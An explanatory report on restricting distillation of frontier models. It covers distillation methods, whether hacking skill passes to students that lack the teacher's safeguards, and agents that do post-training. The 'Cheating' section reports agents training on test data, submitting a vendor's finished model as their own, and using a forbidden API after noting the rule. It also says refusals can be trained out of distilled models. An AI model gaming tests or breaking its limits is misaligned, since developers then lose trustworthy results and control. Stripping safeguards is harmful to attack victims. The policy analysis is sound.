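# Restricting the use of frontier AI models to train or fine-tune other models: the cyber-risk argument and the developers' guardrails

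## What it means to use one model to train another

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models at great expense and sell access to them, usually through a paid interface that lets customers send text and get text back while the model stays on the developer's servers. Some customers use that text to build other AI models. Much of this is routine engineering, and the developers have at times encouraged it. They forbid some of it, however, and now treat it as a security matter as well as a commercial one, chiefly because the second model may gain the first one's hacking ability without its safeguards.

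### The stages of training

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which it uses to turn a passage of text into a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training means adjusting those numbers. The first and largest stage is pretraining, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as learning to predict what comes next from enormous datasets that include much of the public internet. A pretrained model has learned many facts and patterns, but it is not yet a good assistant and may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it.

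Post-training covers all the training after pretraining. An insurer that wants a model to read claim letters and draft replies, for example, has no reason to pretrain one itself. It can start with an open-weight model, which somebody else has paid to pretrain and whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its engineers can then use supervised fine-tuning, which here means collecting a few thousand letters, pairing each with a good reply, and adjusting the parameters to make the good replies more probable.

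In reinforcement learning, the model drafts its own replies instead of copying examples. Each draft is scored, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score might come from a person, from a fixed rule, such as a check that the reply quotes the right policy number, or from another model, which researchers call a reward model.

### Where a frontier model comes in

Suppose the insurer's staff have written only three hundred replies good enough for a model to imitate. A frontier model could write several thousand more. It could also grade the drafts during reinforcement learning, or remove rude or incorrect letters from the insurer's old correspondence. And it could do the engineering, such as writing the training script, starting the job and working out why it crashed.

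These kinds of help affect the finished model differently. When the frontier model writes the examples, the insurer's model trains directly on its sentences and picks up its phrasing and mistakes along with its competence. When the frontier model grades drafts, the smaller model writes the text, but every adjustment follows the frontier model's score, so the smaller model picks up the frontier model's judgement without its prose. If the insurer also asks for an explanation of each score, it has more text to train on. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists such requests among the ways to extract a model's abilities. When the frontier model filters training data, it only selects from texts that other people wrote. When it writes the training script, none of its output ends up in the new model, though the quality of the script can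 determine whether the new model is useful.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* draws a similar boundary. It defines distillation as learning from data that another model produced, such as its answers, its reasoning, or its judgements about which answers are better and why. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Filtering is a borderline case, since a decision to keep a text is a judgement about it, though a thin one. Writing the training code is not distillation under this definition. A rule against training on a model's outputs therefore doesn't prevent an engineer from getting the model's help with the code. A developer that worries about such help needs a separate rule, such as Anthropic's limits in Claude Fable 5 on requests about building frontier models.

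### The distillation objective

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A large network, or an average of several, gave good predictions but cost too much to run for large numbers of users, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted a small network that behaved the same way.

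Their method is easiest to see with a model that sorts things into categories. Say the insurer has a large model that files each letter under water damage, storm damage or theft. For one letter it computes the raw scores 5, 2 and 0, and converts them into probabilities with this formula:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of category i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At T = 5 they are about 52%, 29% and 19%. An ordinary training label would contain only the words "water damage", while the softened probabilities also show that this letter looks a good deal more like a storm claim than a theft, which is part of what the large model has learned about letters in general.

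The student then trains to reproduce those probabilities, by minimising

L = − Σ_k q(k | x) log p(k | x)

where q(k | x) is the teacher's probability for category k given the input x, and p(k | x) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two agree. Hinton and colleagues ran the student at the teacher's high temperature during training and set it back to 1 afterwards. Where they knew the correct labels, they added a second term for those, usually with a smaller weight.

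Researchers trained a small network in the normal way to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. The same network made 74 errors when it was also trained as a "student" to match the softened probabilities of a large "teacher" network, which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single parameter that made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the correction using the test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

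A language model makes a choice of this kind at every word. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation, first by repeating the sum at each position j in the sentence:

L_word = − Σ_j Σ_k q(t_j = k | s, t_<j) log p(t_j = k | s, t_<j)

The source sentence is s, and t_<j stands for the words so far. This version needs the teacher's probability for every entry in its vocabulary at every position. In the English–German experiment, that vocabulary was the fifty thousand most frequent words. Whoever runs the teacher has those probabilities, but a paying customer normally doesn't.

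Kim and Rush also wrote down the objective for whole sentences:

L_seq = − Σ_t q(t | s) log p(t | s)

Nobody can compute this directly, because the sum runs over every possible sentence t. They replaced the teacher's whole distribution with one sentence, ŷ, the most probable translation that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. The objective shrinks to

L ≈ − log p(ŷ | s)

and the teacher's probabilities have dropped out of it. What remains is the ordinary objective of supervised fine-tuning, with a sentence from the teacher where a human's would have been. Kim and Rush noted that one could equally draw a sentence at random according to the teacher's probabilities, and something close to that happens whenever a customer sends a prompt to a paid interface.

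So the second form of distillation needs no access to the teacher's parameters. The teacher supplies only text. Training changes only the student, and to work out the change, the student's owner needs p, the probability that the student assigns to that text. The owner can compute this on its own machines. The teacher's size and internal design don't matter, and neither does the way it splits text into tokens, although differences in tokenization can make it hard to match probabilities between two models.

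Training the student on one teacher translation per source sentence worked, although a single translation seems a crude substitute for the teacher's full probabilities. In the German–English case, it accounted on average for 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000 and produced translations ten times faster. On English–German, training on the teacher's sentences even did better than matching its word probabilities. However, translation is a narrow task, and both models were doing the same one.

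A more recent test comes closer to the situation that worries developers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent 200,000 chat prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and used the answers to train open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. "Black-box" means the student's developer sees only the teacher's text; with "white-box" access, the developer also sees the teacher's probabilities or internal states. Plain fine-tuning on the answers helped a little. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 50.0 to 50.6 on chat prompts held back for testing, where the teacher scored 51.7. On two of the three other prompt sets, it got slightly worse.

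The researchers then tried a more elaborate method that still used only text from the teacher. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, then used reinforcement learning on answers the student wrote itself. Another model acted as the judge, scoring those answers while it continued to learn to tell them from the teacher's. The same Qwen model reached 52.1. When the researchers froze the judge, the student learned to exploit its weaknesses within about 300 training steps, producing rambling answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's.

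The scores of 52.1 and 51.7 are thin evidence that the student had caught up with its teacher. The prompts were mostly everyday conversation, another OpenAI model marked the answers against references it had written itself, and the student began only 1.7 points behind. The scores also don't show whether harder skills transfer in the same way. OpenAI has run its own study of hacking skill.

### An ordinary practice

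Developers routinely distil their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually do so because a smaller version of a flagship model costs less to run, answers faster, and may fit on a phone. The Forum calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the teacher model's developer, usually in breach of its terms. It uses the same techniques as authorised distillation, and the Forum concedes that each method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard.

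Some developers have sold distillation as a service. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) announced a service that stored each prompt and answer when a customer added one setting to its requests. The customer picked a training set from the stored pairs, used it to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, and compared the result with GPT-4o, the expensive model that had written the answers. OpenAI charged its standard fine-tuning prices and gave away two million training tokens a day for the first month. Microsoft offered the same workflow on its Azure cloud and let customers export the stored pairs.

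OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it is not evidence of a security motive.

Customers also distil models themselves, outside any such service. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian report on a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used GPT-4o mini to help translate and process them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A university group can assemble a dataset this small. According to the report,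 distillation is not in itself illegal, and the dispute is over the systematic collection of answers from commercial models to train competing products.

All of this differs from fine-tuning the frontier model itself. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4 through OpenAI changes a version of GPT-4 that stays on OpenAI's servers. The customer never holds the file, and OpenAI decides how long the model runs. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. The insurer's student, by contrast, is a file on the insurer's own machines and will keep working whatever the teacher's developer does later. OpenAI's distillation service combined the two, since the student was a fine-tuned OpenAI model that remained under OpenAI's control.

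### Four motives for restriction

Developers and governments have four different reasons for wanting to limit the use of AI models to train others, and one rule may serve several of them. The first is to prevent cyber misuse. OpenAI warns that someone could distil a model's hacking ability into another model, then use the resulting model for attacks that the original would have refused to assist. The second is to slow AI-driven AI development, on the view that models that build their successors could push progress beyond what people can supervise. The third is to protect a business, because a rival that trains on a developer's answers gets part of an expensive product for the price of the queries. Mediafax notes that the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such use. The fourth is to keep a national lead. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports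 that OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act against distillation by Chinese companies as a threat to national security.

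## How hacking skill can pass to a model without safeguards

The cyber-risk argument against distillation is that a student model may gain its teacher's hacking ability without the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI makes the same argument about biology, but its transfer study deals with hacking.

The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. The teacher is good enough at hacking to be dangerous.
2. Training on its outputs passes a useful part of that ability to the student.
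3. The teacher's safeguards do not pass to the student as well.
4. The student's owner could not soon have got the ability some other way.

People who make the argument often leave out the last claim, though the value of a restriction depends on it. If a free model with the same ability will appear in six months anyway, blocking a copy today delays access to that ability by six months.

### How well frontier models hack

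OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules about dangerous capabilities. The top two levels for hacking are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed. The second is that it can take a broad goal, devise a new way of attacking a well-protected target, and carry out the whole attack.

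OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship until September 2026, as High. It reported that the model could find flaws and write pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target (one with extra defences) by itself. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. OpenAI rates both Critical too, according to a passage of its safety report that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

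Much of the evidence for these ratings comes from OpenAI's own tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write working exploits for known flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Astra may have read about those flaws during training, which could have inflated its score, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. All 20 became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

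OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a web page that ran commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing.

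Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts on recent V8 and Chrome flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Those flaws also date from June to August, so the comparison is fair only if the newer model's training data stop before then. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5% at a quarter of the price per token. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software. One of them let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved.

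The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. With help from the American security company SpecterOps, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak path deliberately left for the model to find. In the set-up described by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no login. It was given only a goal, which was to take administrative control of the Windows computers in the research department.

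Human experts spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and meant it to stay difficult for a long time, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI observed both models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, behaviours it had not seen in its earlier networks.

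| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Recent V8 and Chrome flaws: attempts that ran the model's code | Zero Energy: completed runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 31.5% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | 50.5% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 53.5% | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal servers without breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn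 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

So the teacher models are dangerous enough to make the argument worth considering. In a passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI lists the remaining obstacles between a test result and a real attack. An attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, break into the network, and avoid or outrun any security team. A distilled copy would remove the developer's safeguards but leave the other obstacles.

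AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, which is the right way to learn what a model can do, but someone collecting training data through a normal account meets those safeguards. The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for security problems, but it refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. The collector therefore can't just ask for a few thousand attacks and train a student model on them. The cyber-risk argument applies to a collector who never gets past the safeguards only if hacking ability can pass through outputs that look harmless.

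### What a student learns from harmless work

OpenAI thinks hacking skill can pass to a model without safeguards because defensive and offensive work overlap. For example, if a customer asks for a fix to a program that crashes whenever somebody uploads a file with a very long name, the model has to work out why the long name causes the crash and what the program damages in memory. An attacker would want to know the same things. A student model trained on thousands of such explanations might get better at finding flaws for any user, including an attacker.

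On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of this possibility. The teacher model did coding and defensive security tasks, and OpenAI trained student models on records of that work. Every training run started from the same pretrained student, so any difference between the finished students had to come from the training that followed.

OpenAI compared two kinds of record given to the student. The first contained what users normally see: the final answer, a summary of the teacher's reasoning, and its tool interactions, such as the commands it ran and their output. The second contained the teacher's exact reasoning traces, the intermediate text that OpenAI withholds from users. For example, a summary might show only that the teacher tested for a memory error and found one. The exact trace would also include the other explanations it tried first and why it rejected them.

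After supervised fine-tuning, the students that had seen the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave the students further reinforcement learning. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, the exact-trace student led only when it could use the most computation OpenAI tested. With less, the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is how much computation a model may use on a problem when it is tested, mostly by writing more text before it answers. The Asianet Newsable report does not mention that the advantage reversed at lower budgets.

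OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability transfers. That is reasonable as far as it goes. But the comparison answers a narrower question than the one the cyber-risk argument depends on, and a little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let a_0 be the student's score on a hacking test before it has seen any of the teacher's work. Let a_v be its score after training on what users normally see, and a_r its score after training on exact traces. Then:

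transfer from ordinary outputs = a_v − a_0

extra transfer from the traces = a_r − a_v

OpenAI compared a_r with a_v. The argument also needs a_v − a_0, because ordinary outputs are what every paying customer gets.

In an invented example, a student model scores 20 before training, 40 after training on ordinary outputs, and 45 when reasoning traces are added. Hiding the reasoning perfectly would remove only 5 of the 25 points gained, leaving most of the transfer in place. If the scores were instead 20, 22 and 27, hiding the reasoning would remove 5 of the 7 points gained. The gap between OpenAI's two students would be 5 points in both cases.

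Isolating a frontier teacher's contribution would require a second student that did the same tasks with answers from a weaker model or from people. The difference a_v − a_0 would not be enough, because a student that practises thousands of coding problems may improve at security work whoever wrote the solutions. If the second student improved just as much, restricting access to the frontier model would achieve little.

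The reversal after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. A student that copies long reasoning traces may learn to reason at length, which would make it run out of a small budget before finishing but help it when the budget is large. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may let both students discover their own methods, so their starting points matter less. The reported results don't distinguish between these explanations.

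The reversal weakens the case for treating exact traces as the main danger, because a serious developer would not stop after fine-tuning. But an attacker with a hard target would probably use the largest token budget available. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If hard attacks need that many, the top of OpenAI's range may be the relevant part.

Published research gives a better idea of the total gain, though from a more direct kind of training. In two 2025 studies, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues trained open-weight models on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of the commands a model typed and the replies it received. Both studies used capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag.

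*Cyber-Zero* used write-ups, in which players explain how they won, because it had no working copies of the old challenges, which often disappear once a contest ends. Language models simulated the sessions from these write-ups, producing both the player's commands and the computer's replies without running any real programs. Training on the simulated sessions raised scores by up to 13.1 percentage points across three sets of challenges. The best model trained this way, with 32 billion parameters, roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

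The other study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used real programs. Zhuo and colleagues rebuilt 658 challenges so that each ran in its own sealed environment, let models attempt them, and trained student models on only 486 sessions that had been shown to succeed. Training raised scores by up to 11.6 points, and the best student solved 31.9% of the test challenges at the first attempt.

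Both studies compare a student with itself before training, so they measure the total gain, which OpenAI's comparison does not. They support the claim that model-written records can make an open-weight model better at hacking exercises, and CTF-Dojo suggests that a few records can be enough. This fits CNAS's broader point that a developer can use distillation to target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the result depends partly on how many outputs the collector can get and how much computing power is available for training.

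Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo are weaker evidence for OpenAI's particular worry. Their student models were trained and tested on the same kind of task, capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI is concerned that skills learned from debugging and defence will transfer to attack, which is a bigger change of task. In Cyber-Zero, some of the knowledge also came from the people who wrote the write-ups, not just from the teacher model. CTF-Dojo's student trained on only 486 examples, which is very few for learning to hack. Part of its gain may come from learning to work through a long session without stopping early or repeating itself, which would help it use security knowledge it already had.

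Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training on a frontier model's harmless outputs can raise another model's hazardous ability, which makes OpenAI's larger inference more believable. It is less clear how much of the ability of a teacher like GPT-6.2 Astra a student model could acquire. Solving a contest puzzle is very different from spending fifteen hours inside an unfamiliar network, inventing techniques and repairing one's own tools, and neither Cyber-Zero nor CTF-Dojo tested that kind of work. There is good evidence that some hacking ability transfers, but little evidence on whether the most dangerous part does.

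### What stays on the developer's servers

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests. Separate systems called classifiers check for misuse during conversations, and investigators look for it afterwards. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts that seem risky and limits the most advanced security work to users it has approved.

Most of these safeguards cannot pass to a student model because they are not part of the teacher model. The classifiers and account checks run on OpenAI's computers, so they don't apply to a student running on someone else's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes monitoring that covers every task where Astra uses tools and can stop one that looks unauthorised. That monitoring doesn't cover the student either.

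Refusals are different, since they come from the model's own training. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set that OpenAI designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A student could inherit some of this behavior. If the training data contain refusals, the student will learn to refuse, just as it learns the teacher's phrasing. It might even pick up general caution from a teacher that is careful in everything it writes.

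This offers little protection against an owner who wants a hacking tool, who has no reason to keep refusals in the training data and can go on training the student afterwards. OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 when early tests showed that the new models resisted such tricks less well than GPT-6 Astra had, but it has no way to correct a student it doesn't control.

The claim that the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model is the strongest part of the argument, at least when the new model's owner is malicious. An honest company that distils a model can build its own safeguards, and some do. But if it publishes the parameters, anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away and run the model without the company's filters.

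But these risks are not unique to distillation. An open-weight model that reached the same ability through its developer's own research would be just as easy to strip of its refusals. The student is dangerous because it can hack and nobody supervises it, and the harm to a victim is the same wherever it learned to hack. So the case for restricting distillation in particular depends on whether distillation produces such models sooner.

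### How long the owner would otherwise wait

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the range would be mid-March to mid-June. These dates simply extrapolate from an estimate that predates both models, and the wait could be longer if the models were an unusually large step. The dates agree with AISI's more recent view, as reported by Fakti.bg, that open-weight models with comparable hacking ability may appear in 2027.

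Chinese developers' lag of four to seven months already reflects whatever distillation is going on, so it doesn't show how much delay restrictions on distillation could add. If these developers learn a good deal from American models today, they would be further behind without distillation. Suppose the lag is six months now and would be ten if nobody could distil. Blocking distillation completely would then add four months. If the lag would be only seven months without distillation, blocking it would add one. Nobody can directly observe what the lag would be without distillation, and much of the dispute about distillation is over how long it would be.

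In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Sebastian Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. He points to Arena, a public leaderboard, where the gap fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, state in a joint advisory that Chinese companies which distil on an industrial scale see much shorter development times and lower costs. China's commerce ministry denies the accusations and says the United States has extensively distilled Chinese models.

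The shrinking gap is weak evidence that distillation is the cause, because Chinese companies' own research, better chips or more engineers would also narrow it. Elbaum is also writing about America's military lead, which any kind of catching up threatens. The cyber-risk argument depends on the more specific claim that distillation speeds up *hacking* ability, and a general leaderboard can't show that.

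Elbaum also describes distillation as a way to cut down the expensive, data-heavy part of building a model and replace it with imitation, but this overstates what the known cases show. The student models in OpenAI's study, Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo had all been pretrained before they were trained on a teacher's examples. The agencies count billions of tokens taken from American models since late 2024, while large developers pretrain on trillions. Billions of tokens are a lot for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can make a difference, but too few to replace pretraining.

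Ryan Fedasiuk, by contrast, argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that distillation explains less than the debate in Washington assumes. He still wants sanctions on Chinese companies that collect data by fraud. His doubt about the size of the effect fits what is known about training. A developer that wants a strong model still needs a good pretrained base, a lot of computing power and engineers who can run reinforcement learning. OpenAI's study suggests that reinforcement learning can even cancel out the benefit of better examples.

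The evidence suggests that distillation helps, probably most in teaching particular skills during post-training, but nobody appears to have shown how many months it saves in developing hacking skill.

Restricting American models also leaves other models available as teachers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher on their own machines can ask it anything and read all of its reasoning without risking the loss of an account. The teacher is somewhat less capable than the best closed model, but only months behind if AISI is right.

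A criminal group is unlikely to have the money or staff to distil a frontier model well, but it can wait for a large company to do so and publish the result. Once one open-weight model has the hacking skill, everyone else can copy it from there without facing the original developer's safeguards. Restricting the closed model can delay that first copy but has no effect on later copies made from the open one.

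Supporters of the restrictions can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a delay of months is useful. When a defender uses a frontier model to find a flaw and the software's maintainers fix it, an attacker who gets an equally good model six months later has one fewer flaw to find. OpenAI reported the two zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in V8 so that the maintainers could fix them. If defenders do the same across widely used software, they can remove many of the easiest targets before attackers get comparable models.

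How much they gain depends on how fast everyone else installs the patches. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. He admits none of this advice is new, and organisations that have ignored it for years may well not act on it in the extra months.

The safeguards also reduce defenders' head start. OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky security requests when it released GPT-6.2. It acknowledged that this hinders some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work it allows. Approved users can get wider access through its Daybreak programme. A small company that maintains widely used software without that approval has to look for flaws in it with a weaker tool than the one OpenAI is trying to keep from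 attackers.

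## How much a frontier model helps someone build another model

A frontier model can also do engineering work on somebody else's model, writing the training code, building practice tasks, adjusting settings and running experiments. It usually does this as an agent, meaning software around the model lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next step.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ten hours to make a pretrained Google model, Gemma-3-4B, better at writing short Python functions. Opus 4.5 searched for a public dataset, wrote a training script and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the job hit a time limit with 38% of the work done. Opus 4.5 cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, trained again, tracked down a missing configuration file, and used the last 48 minutes for a run on 30,000 examples.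 Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The fees for using Opus 4.5 came to $4.62.

### Ten hours on one chip

PostTrainBench repeats this exercise with many agents. Each gets ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, with internet access but no starter code or training data. It must improve one of four small open-weight models on one of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, Python, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to another program. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different model.

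Rank and colleagues compared the results with the official versions of the same models, which Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face had post-trained themselves. To combine the seven tests into one score, they gave each test i the weight

w_i = 1 / (o_i − b_i)

and scaled the weights to add up to 1. Here b_i is the untrained model's score and o_i is the official version's. With these weights, an agent's progress from the untrained score to the official one is simply its average progress over the seven tests:

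(S_agent − S_base) / (S_official − S_base) = (1/7) Σ_i (a_i − b_i) / (o_i − b_i)

where a_i is the agent's score on test i and S is the combined score. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. The untrained models scored 7.5 and the official versions 51.1, so Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had managed only 9.9.

Even the 36% figure is generous. On the science questions, Opus 4.6 raised the average from 8.5% to 25.5%, which counts as 61% of the gap on that test. But the questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would get 25%. The untrained models had scored below chance largely because they gave answers in the wrong format, so the agent may have taught them the format without teaching them any science. Rank and colleagues also got the untrained models to 18.1 just by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and dropping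 the chat formatting, a gain about two-thirds as large as Opus 4.6's.

Agents did much better when they had one narrow goal and a clear score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and the agent could optimize for one test at the expense of everything else. The agents used supervised fine-tuning almost exclusively. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks.

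### Cheating

Rank and colleagues used another language model to check for cheating, and replaced the score of any run it caught with the untrained model's score. In one set of runs, this checker flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. Opus 4.6 had the best score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. It copied test problems into scripts that were supposed to generate new examples, and once renamed the functions but left the problems the same. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one of Alibaba's models and submitted Alibaba's finished version instead.

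GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test itself, apparently because the file containing the test questions is labeled "train". Its 89% result should come from a run that didn't do this, but the judge can make mistakes, so it deserves some caution.

In another session, the same agent noted early on that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid API to write training data. After hours of failed training it did so anyway, using GPT-4o mini as the teacher. The researchers think the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see. The agent had been given the engineering work and turned to distillation on its own, which suggests that the two kinds of help won't always stay separate. Rank and colleagues expect that agents will need distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods to catch up with the official versions.

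Cheating also makes the help less useful, because a developer that trusts an agent that cheats may end up with a model that does its actual job poorly despite scoring well on the chosen test.

### Newer agents

Later agents score much higher. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four models. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 4.5, and Alibaba's official version scored 44.8.

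| Model doing the engineering | Score with Qwen3-4B | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 57% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9 | 38% |

The March figures are averages over four models, so the two sets are not directly comparable, but the jump is too big for that difference alone to explain. Progress is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Alibaba's version on function calling, 93.5% to 84%, and came close on the science questions and health advice, but in creative writing it scored 13.6 to the Alibaba version's 49.2.

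Researchers are also improving the software around the agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by organising the work better, for example by recording which datasets an agent has tried and what happened. RSI-Dojo instead generates post-training tasks, records agents working on them, and uses the records to train a model to do post-training. If this works well, a developer could teach a model it already owns to do this work, and would depend less on renting a frontier model.

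### Faster code and faster research

Anthropic tests a smaller piece of the work by giving its models a program that trains a small language model and asking them to make the program run faster. The improved program ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026.

That is a large gain in eleven months, but its size depends on how slow the original program was. A company whose engineers have already spent months tuning their code has far less waste to remove. The test also fixes the model's design, data and goal. It doesn't measure whether Claude can choose better data, recognise a promising idea, or keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and it doesn't show that the finished model would be better.

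Nor does code that runs 52 times faster mean that a project finishes 52 times sooner. Suppose a fraction f of a project's time goes on work that an agent speeds up by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

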